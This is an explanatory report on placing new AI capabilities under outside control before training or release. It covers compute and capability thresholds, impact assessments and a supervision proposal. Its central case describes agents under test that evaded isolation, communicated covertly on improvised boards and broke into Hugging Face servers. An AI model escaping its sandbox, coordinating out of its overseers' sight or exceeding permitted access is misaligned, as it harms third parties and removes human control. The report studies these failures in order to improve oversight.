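# How new AI capabilities can be placed under outside control before they are built or released

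## Why set rules before a capability exists

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to put new artificial intelligence capabilities under outside control, meaning control by rules and people that the developer does not command. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding software flaws unaided, whether or not anyone intended it. A few of these measures apply before a developer builds a system, most apply between building and public release, and some apply only after release. Timing matters because developers often learn what a system can do only once it exists, and some harms cannot be undone by then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, temporarily lost control of a system it never intended to release.

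### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

From May 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several new models, the trained programs at the core of AI systems. It ran these models as agents. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) describes agents as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for the next prompt. Many of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work without access to the internet or to one another. Without a human directing the individual steps, they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages on an improvised board, and entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

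The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Some of its tasks may have no known solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

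OpenAI staff had seen signs of this early. The first message on the board dates from 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed an agent using the board, along with internet access that agents should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the board and let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service that carried the board. The people leading the repair did not know about the board and cleared it by accident when they rebuilt the service. Testing then resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. Much of the detail came out on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings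 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an early analysis by Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP, emphasised detection, because the monitoring had apparently missed the behaviour, which came to light through the outage. According to the August account, however, employees had noticed the behaviour twice before the outage, but these sightings did not lead to a decision. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI admitted that it had at first understood the affair mainly as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to unwanted strategies to solve hard tasks.

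In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the incident. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control had now come together in a real system: a goal at odds with human intentions, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that the end of this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of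 control is or how soon one might happen.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say that agents take harmful shortcuts when they are given a fixed goal, their legitimate options are removed and norms are weak. In their view, OpenAI is to blame for neglecting security engineering, and ordinary corporate liability already gives grounds to act. The panel also called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but the two sides disagree about whether good engineering and liability would be enough for more capable agents. This disagreement matters less for timing, because a duty to secure the test environment and a duty to check the model's goals would both have had to bind OpenAI in May or June, while the model was still inside the company.

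### Models, weights and who holds them

Much of what outsiders can do depends on who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training sets those numbers through a long and expensive computation. Afterwards, anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

A hosted model runs only on computers that its provider controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can refuse a request, add a filter or cut off access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer control the copies. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can be hosted or open-weight, as can much weaker models.

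Companies often use a model themselves before any release, for instance to write code or do research. This is called internal deployment. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion was only ever deployed internally. It was a research model comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the incident to a lesser degree.

### The stages at which outsiders can step in

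A regulator, court or independent tester could in principle intervene at any point from a model's planning to its everyday use. In practice, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes, outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The paper also points out that release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, people have already chosen the training environments and tests, and classed certain incidents as minor. Staff made a decision of this kind when they let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

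When a developer decides to train a model, it knows the planned computing power, data, budget and training method. It can extrapolate general performance from smaller models, but it cannot list the particular abilities that will emerge. In principle, the developer can still abandon the plan, but financial commitments make that harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that last for years.

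Evidence starts to appear during training. The developer can test intermediate versions, and it can halt the run or return to an earlier version, though it loses the computing already spent. OpenAI had such evidence without knowing it until a review after the incident. The review found that agents' probing of their surroundings and their unauthorised messages to one another had become more frequent over the course of a training run, and that the training had rewarded some of the probing. Agents run code and use tools during training, so the process is not sealed. The first message on the board, for example, came from a training run.

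Once a model is finished, its developer can properly measure what it can do, and the developer's staff can start to use it. The developer can still lock the model away, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the research model's weights, but it cannot undo what the model has already done to others. Testing is also a risk. To learn what its models were capable of, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies to the products it sells, which also made it easier for them to do damage.

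Before a model is released, outsiders know little beyond what the company tells them. Küsters argues that the European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and requires incident reports only from providers whose models are already on it. If so, the Act probably did not require anyone to report the most consequential AI security incident to date. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In mid-September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) noted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that details of many more episodes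 involving OpenAI's agents had surfaced within two weeks, including agents' use of an old wiki site to communicate.

In a limited release, selected outside users get access to the model and try tasks and attacks that the developer's own testers did not think of. If the model is hosted, the provider can still easily withdraw access, but those users keep whatever they have learned or made with it.

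General release brings far more users and therefore far more evidence, including of misuse. A provider can still restrict or withdraw a hosted model afterwards, though doing so disrupts customers who have built products on it. A developer that releases open weights cannot control the copies others have downloaded.

Researchers must wait until some time after a model's release to study its effects on people, firms and institutions instead of predicting them. By then, a provider can change only the future use of a hosted model. Withdrawing one model also does not remove the capability from the world. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own models soon.

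### The Collingridge dilemma

As a technology develops, society learns more about its effects but has less room to act. The British scholar David Collingridge described this pattern in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course cheaply but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is part of the economy and daily life, and controlling it is expensive and slow. One of Collingridge's examples is the car. An early British royal commission considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem, so a law written then to prevent future harm would presumably have dealt with dust.

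AI makes the early half of the dilemma worse. Car designers know what they are building a car to do, but the developers of a model choose its training data, method and goal, then test the result to find out which abilities it has acquired. For example, OpenAI trained some agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes that this training led to the unauthorised cooperation between agents on separate tasks.

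Controlling a technology late is also harder with AI, because a model's weights are a computer file. Copying them requires no factory, so a capability can spread before anyone has studied its effects. Collingridge could assume that waiting brings knowledge, but that assumption is weaker for AI. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), summarises what the UN panel calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need reliable data before they regulate, but by the time enough data exist, the technology may have moved on. Regulators who wait may therefore gain a thorough understanding of a model that few people still use.

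AI is in one respect easier to control than cars. A manufacturer that discovers a fault has to reach every vehicle on the road, while the provider of a hosted model can update it for every user by making one change on its own computers. That change need not alter the model's weights. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is one company's measurement of one behaviour, but it suggests that late correction can be easy where the provider still holds the weights. The provider must also control its own machines, and it cannot take that for granted if agents gain administrator access, as they did to one of OpenAI's research clusters in July.

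Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can correct later without much difficulty or expense, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the dilemma. This advice weakens the common objection that nobody can write rules for an AI capability that does not yet exist. A rule can specify who must stop what if a certain sign appears, without predicting whether it will. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level fixed beforehand, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The objection still has some force, because rule-makers can pick the wrong sign to watch, much as the royal commission did with dust, or hold up a harmless and useful system. Someone must therefore be able to revise an early rule.

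### What "before deployment" usually means

Most measures labeled "pre-deployment" take effect after a developer has built the model, because no one can test a model or judge its abilities until it exists. Lawmakers responded to the incident with proposals that also depend on an existing model. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes calls in Congress for incident reports and mandatory testing before deployment, alongside the shutdown bill.

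Such measures are still worth considering, because a developer can still lock up an unreleased model and the public does not yet depend on it. But a gate, a point where work or release must stop until the developer meets a stated condition, protects only against what happens after it. A gate at public release would not have applied to the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. A rule covering that model would have had to apply during internal testing, during training, or at the decision to train. When a developer is deciding whether to train a model, there are no test results yet, so outsiders can only question the developer about its plan.

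## The questions a developer should answer first

Before a company trains a model, outsiders can ask it what the new capability will constrain, who will be responsible for it, and whether the company could withdraw it. The company can answer without test results, but it must first make decisions such as which networks an agent may reach during training, or whether the weights will ever leave its own machines. A company that has no answer probably hasn't made the decision yet, which is useful to know before training starts.

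### What the capability constrains

In one sense, this question is about what contains the capability. An AI agent works within limits on the networks it can reach, the passwords it holds, the money it can spend and the actions that need a person's approval. Because these limits are part of the agent's surroundings, the developer can list them before the model exists. A good list doesn't guarantee that the limits will hold. OpenAI could have supplied one before its agents got around their restrictions in 2026. The developer therefore also has to explain how its staff would notice that a limit had failed and what they would do next.

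The question can also mean whose choices the capability itself will limit. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that a technical design can settle a question of power among people, much as a law can. Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Drawing on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that the bridges kept out buses and the poorer and Black New Yorkers who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the parkways' rules barred buses anyway.

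Winner also gives an example of harm that he did not think anyone had plotted. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford, and nobody consulted the farmhands. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a related argument about software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He named four forces that regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the world as people have built it. Online, the architecture is code. For instance, the internet service AOL limited chat rooms to 23 people, so its members could not gather in a crowd, regardless of the law on free assembly. People can break a law and argue about it in court afterwards,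 but code usually prevents the act, and the people it affects may never learn that somebody chose the limit. Lessig concluded that programmers make the kind of choices legislatures make, and that the public should have a say in them.

The two meanings can conflict. If a developer gives a flaw-finding model only to selected companies, criminals cannot rent it, but every other company's security now depends partly on the developer's choice of recipients. Tighter limits on a capability often give more power to whoever sets them, so a developer should have to answer for both at once. Its answer about other people's choices will be less complete, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everyone the model will affect, whereas the Californian researchers knew their machine was for tomatoes. The developer can still name the uses it intends and the people it has consulted.

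### Who answers for it

Answering for a decision means explaining it and facing some consequence if it was a bad one. Legal liability is one such consequence, but a company can decide who must explain the decision long before any court is involved.

With AI, at least two organisations could be responsible: the provider that built the model and the deployer that uses it, such as a hospital, bank or ministry. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, compares public frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and finds more support for spreading responsibility than for giving the provider the last word. A provider knows the model best and may see a danger first, but it often does not know the deployer's contracts, local rules or internal approvals, and it does not bear most of the consequences of a particular action. Giving it the last word therefore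 risks what Wang calls "authority without consequence". The paper concludes that providers should keep strong authority over whether a dangerous capability is released, while deployers should decide whether an agent may carry out a specific action, such as changing a production system.

Under this division, the developer alone answers for the decision to train, because there is no deployer yet at the planning stage. Identifying the responsible person within the company is harder. A safety committee or "the organisation" can explain a decision but is difficult to hold to account afterwards, so Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on naming a person.

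### Whether it can be recalled

A developer can largely tell from its plans whether it could recall a model after release, since it can cut off access to a model it hosts but cannot get back weights it has published. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to car manufacturing, where the maker must be able to find every car it sold. They argue that a maker unable to recall its cars was not in control when it shipped them.

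Keeping a step reversible is valuable in itself, but whether a step can be reversed also affects how much the other two questions matter. A company that can reverse a step has some room for error about the limits on a capability or about who should decide. If the company cannot reverse it, control requires that somebody be able to prevent the step beforehand.

### The "Who Can Say No?" proposal

*Who Can Say No?*, which Rosenbacke and colleagues published in October 2026, is the fullest recent attempt to turn such questions into a working scheme. It appeared a month after the heads of several leading laboratories had said that none of them could slow down alone. The paper covers institutions and assumes that the technical means of stopping a system exist. It defines control as a situation in which identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action while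 stopping still makes a difference, and face consequences if they fail to do so.

Their own three questions mostly expand on who answers for a capability, and they want every laboratory, investor, regulator and deployer to answer them publicly. The first is who inside the organisation can say no to a capability and who is accountable for saying yes. The second is who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what that outsider can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

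An acceptable answer names the person who owns the decision, gives the date the arrangement takes effect, includes a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation. A laboratory that has never stopped anything may say so, and the paper rates that admission above a description of a process. The paper does not treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can reflect either a vigilant supervisor or poor work earlier on. It gives more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge.

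Three measures would produce these answers. The first is a decision record. Before a consequential decision takes effect, staff write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and on what grounds, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later they add what happened. An outside supervisor reads the full record, and the public gets a summary that names the decision owner. Challengers' names stay confidential so that junior staff can object safely. If something goes badly wrong, a review judges whether the decision owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not how the decision turned out. People who fear blame for bad outcomes avoid hard cases, like surgeons who turn away the sickest patients to protect their death rates.

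The record also covers AI agents, because an agent can keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has left. Each agent needs an owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose requires, and an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they call the figure rough because a vendor of control tools paid for the survey.

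The second measure is a supervisor inside each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access, independent funding and the power to halt certain actions. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators with employee-level access, but according to the paper, nobody has given such evaluators the power to stop anything. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none pays its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a laboratory from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The power over training runs would apply before the model exists, which is rare among such proposals.

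This design comes from banking. A bank supervisor is paid by the state or through a levy, works inside the bank, and has powers ranging from sending a letter to withdrawing the bank's licence. It uses the mild powers constantly and the severe ones almost never. In the United States, this arrangement began without a law, before there was a central bank, when the New York clearing house inspected its members in response to rumours. The clearing house published its findings and could suspend or expel banks that failed the inspection. Legislation came later, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect AI supervision to move from contract to law in the same way.

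Their own account of banking shows that supervision can fail. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The comparison is also weak where a laboratory does not want to cooperate. A bank needed the clearing house for its daily business, but a laboratory facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work to another country. The authors hope that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers will insist on supervision, but they concede that only a law will bind unwilling laboratories.

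The third measure is a pair of published times. One is how long a laboratory took to build a model, from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The other is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review. The independent body, not the laboratory, would decide beforehand what counts as a completed review. The main concern is whether a laboratory starts on the next model while serious questions about the last one remain open, a problem called "review debt". No particular ratio between the two times is safe or unsafe. Each laboratory would therefore publish in advance what it must finish before it takes the next major step. This would give outsiders some control before training, because starting a new model would depend on the findings about the previous one. It would not help with the first model that shows a new danger.

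In the Hugging Face incident, about two months passed after the first signs before OpenAI recognized what they meant. The clocks should reveal this kind of delay. A laboratory that kept the clocks itself could cheat, for instance by starting the building clock late, so the proposal would have the supervisor keep both.

For now, however, they ask laboratories only to publish the decision records, the names of the people who hold each power, the clocks and the completion rule. A laboratory could do this alone and without revealing anything about its models' capabilities. Giving the supervisor the power to stop a training run would require a contract, and making that power last would require a law. So the part of the scheme available immediately gives outsiders information about decisions before training but no power over them.

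To show that none of this is new, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee, quarantine, the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, and the cord that any worker on a Toyota line can pull to halt production. They report that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is their main argument for starting small, but the evidence for it is weak because they sorted the mechanisms by which question each one illustrates and did not systematically record how each began. Some, such as Ulysses tied to the mast or Karl Popper's principle of falsifiability, are not institutions. The researchers call the list illustrative and say it is not evidence that arrangements from other fields will work for AI.

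The authors also acknowledge that none of the research on accountability, regulation and organisations that run hazardous systems establishes that the measures will work, though it helps explain why they look as they do and how they might fail. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Questionnaires already in use

Apart from the one-line purpose for each agent, *Who Can Say No?* has little about the people whose choices a capability will limit. Government questionnaires cover them better. Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for systems that make or support administrative decisions. They answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The topics include effects on people's rights, health and income,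 how long a decision lasts, and whether anyone can reverse it.

The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum 169 points, puts the system in one of four impact levels. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III (high impact). If the department earns 62 safeguard points, which meets the 80% threshold, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II (moderate impact). The level determines, among other things, what type of peer review the system needs and how much humans must take part in its decisions.

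Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, before anyone has built the system, and again before it goes into production. When a department does not know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score, a rule that would be dangerous for frontier AI. Officials can find out most of the answers for an ordinary benefits system, but the developer of a new kind of model knows little about its abilities, so the model could get a low risk score simply because the answers are unknown. A questionnaire for new capabilities should treat an unknown answer as a high risk until somebody finds out. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials in charge describe the tool as a work in progress.

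The European Union asks its questions later, and of the organisations that deploy a system rather than its developer. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm those people might suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a supervisory authority, but Article 27 doesn't require them to wait for its approval.

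No deployer has had to do this yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act to delay the start until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 27 covers. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

Neither questionnaire would apply to a company like OpenAI when it decides to train a model. Canada's covers government departments, and the European one covers organisations that use a finished system, with the developer only supplying them with information.

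### The questions applied to a planned agent

Suppose a company wants to train an agent that finds flaws in software and writes exploits, which are programs that attackers use to break in through those flaws. The table gives two sets of answers the company might publish before training. All names, dates and figures in it are invented.

| Question | Evasive answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
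| What holds the agent in? | It will run in a secure environment with advanced monitoring. | It will run on one cluster with no route to the internet. In January outside testers tried for two weeks to get an older agent out and succeeded twice. Engineers have closed both routes. The testers return on 2 March, and training will not start before they finish. |
| Whose choices will it limit? | It will help defenders everywhere. | The company will decide who hears of a flaw first. Volunteers who maintain 25 programs have agreed to take 60 reports a month between them. The agent stops searching when 120 reports await a fix. |
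| Who answers for it? | A safety committee oversees all high-risk work. | Research director Ana Brandt owns the decision to train. Any engineer on call may stop the run without asking, and must do so if the agent sends anything outside the cluster. In a drill on 14 January an engineer stopped every agent in six minutes while an outside tester watched. |
| Can the company take it back? | It can withdraw access at any time. | It can delete the weights, which will stay on two clusters. It cannot take back an exploit that someone has copied. Eleven employees will have access to the exploits. |

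The evasive answers might all be true, but nothing could show them to be false. The checkable answers contain bad news, such as the two escapes and the exploits that nobody can recall, and an outsider could confirm or refute almost every sentence in them. The company can also give these answers before the new agent exists, because it can test its isolation and stop procedure with an older agent. But a more capable agent may find a way out that the older one and the testers missed, so the company would have to repeat the tests during training.

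If OpenAI had decided in advance that unauthorised communication ends a run, the staff who handled the alert of 27 June 2026 would not have had to weigh it against the value of the test.

### Whether the answers change decisions

Questionnaires easily turn into paperwork. In 2023, fifteen Dutch government projects tried out an assessment of how algorithms affect fundamental rights. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants could not tell when they had answered a question adequately, and that not all organisations had thought about why they were doing the assessment. It warns that people might treat the assessment as a formality. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk with Canada's public register of government AI systems. The register presents these systems as reliable tools and gives people little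 basis for challenging a decision, so it could become a "performative compliance exercise". Companies also lack a common standard, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues), which draws on 107 assessments carried out with people who build systems at a large online platform.

Sceptical participants in the Dutch trial came away positively surprised, and in some cases the discussion raised ethical problems so serious that the people responsible had to review the project, even though it infringed no fundamental right. But these organisations had volunteered and had expert moderators, and participants who feel better informed may not decide differently. An outside developer commented that asking questions early risks "a catch-22", because too much may still be unclear in a preliminary phase to answer them properly. Straatman and colleagues observe that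 an assessment can mainly steer the design of a project that is just starting, while for one that is nearly finished it can inform the decision on whether to go ahead.

San José, California, is a rare case in which both an assessment and a changed decision can be traced. The city had mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle and was training software to recognise objects in the street, including potholes, tents and lived-in vehicles. During the trial, the research institute Data & Society ran an assessment with community groups. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people rather than help them, which is Winner's question about whose choices a technology limits. After a front-page report in *The Guardian* and a public outcry, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety.

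In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) give the newspaper most of the credit for making the city act. But road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, so the assessment seems to have given the city its new direction once the press had forced a change. This is only one case, and Young and Kneese worked on the assessment themselves, but it suggests that a public answer has more effect than a private one. City staff told them that an assessment held in public, or published sooner, could have addressed some of the concerns in the newspaper's article.

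Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the same problem with their own questions. They predict that every laboratory will express support, that most will publish fluent answers that are impossible to check, and that investors will conclude that someone has dealt with the matter. They propose demanding evidence of use, such as the number of decisions that changed after a challenge and the date of the last tested stop, and publishing any answer without such evidence as a non-answer under the laboratory's name.

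This is a better defence than asking for more detail, because a company cannot honestly report a drill that it never held, but it is still incomplete. A laboratory could raise its count of changed decisions by recording trivial challenges, and the paper accepts that people will manipulate the numbers as soon as they matter. It relies on the supervisor to check the original logs and on a small independent body to judge the answers, but neither exists yet. Until they do, the company supplies both the answer and the evidence for it. The stop on training also has a gap, because it would apply only to runs above a stated amount of computing power, which someone would have to choose before knowing what the model can do.

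## Thresholds and tests that decide what may proceed

A rule for new AI systems needs a threshold, a measured level above which it applies, so that it covers frontier models but not student projects. Before training, the only measure anyone can state with much precision is the amount of computation the developer plans to use. Once a model exists, testers can measure its capabilities, which are closer to what the rule is meant to address, but testing takes longer and the results are easier to dispute.

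### Counting computing power

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

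A developer can also calculate the same figure from the hardware. If it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed on average, they would reach the figure in about 104 days. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both an architecture-based and a hardware-based approach. A developer knows roughly what to enter in either calculation before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check the hardware-based one.

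The example model is above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Article 51 of the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold have "high impact capabilities" and gives their providers extra duties. The model is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and in the reporting requirement of US Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would make training illegal above a set level, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of these four would ban the example model, and the other two would only license or monitor it.

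The rules also differ in which computing they count. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the European total includes fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and generating synthetic training data, while the American order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The formula above covers only the main training run, so the European total for the example model would be higher than 3.6 × 10²⁵. A developer just under a threshold has a reason to move work to a stage the rule doesn't count.

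### Why computing power is a weak proxy

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. At the fast end, it would take less than 3 × 10²¹, which is below the 10²³ that the European guidelines use to decide whether something is a general-purpose model. The range is too wide to show how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date.

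A developer can also use more computing after training, by having a model produce many answers and pick the best, or work through a problem at length before replying. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts. None of the training thresholds Ansari reviews counts this later computing.

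In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability without repeating the expensive training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation and the reuse of existing models can also keep a developer below a compute threshold, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

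A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold. Raising it would let regulators concentrate on fewer models, but more of the small, efficient ones would fall below it.

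For these reasons, few defenders of compute thresholds want to rely on them alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treated them as an initial filter, and Ansari takes the same view. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that a very large training run should bring scrutiny automatically, but a small one should not be exempt just because it is small.

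### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-maintained software and breaking in through it without human help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no figure for parameters or compute. It adds that the boundary depends on a model's tools, permissions and surroundings. The same weights might therefore fall below a threshold in a chat window and above it when the model can run programs on a network.

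Each threshold normally comes with a required safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as an "if-then" rule. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, then a measure of protection must reach its own set level, and the developer pauses if it cannot. For the flaw-finding model, the required protection might be that outside attackers try for a month to steal the weights and fail. The paper also calls for a safety margin, because a dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly. If a developer tests for the exact ability it fears, the first positive result comes when the model already has it. With a margin, the developer would test for something easier, such as exploiting a flaw that the testers have pointed out.

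Companies have mostly written these thresholds themselves, often with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a model has crossed the line. Anyone can apply a compute threshold and get the same result, but compute is a poor guide to danger. Capability is a better one, though the result depends on who designs and runs the test. Many governments may not be ready to do that testing. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation.

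### Forecasts of what a model will be able to do

A capability threshold that applies before training has to rely on forecasts because there is no model to test yet, and recent forecasts have been mixed at best in their accuracy.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's predictions with results at the end of 2025. The median forecaster expected models to solve 40% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they solved 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is a problem for anyone designing tests that decide whether a model may proceed, because hacking is the ability here that such tests would most likely cover.

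In a longer comparison published in October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

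Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, four times out of five. It did so in April. The worst miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

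Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Todd points out that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same gain in percentage points each year will guess far too low. But Todd also used trends halfway between the slower growth before 2024 and the faster growth after it. The faster growth continued, though no formula would have determined beforehand which trend to use.

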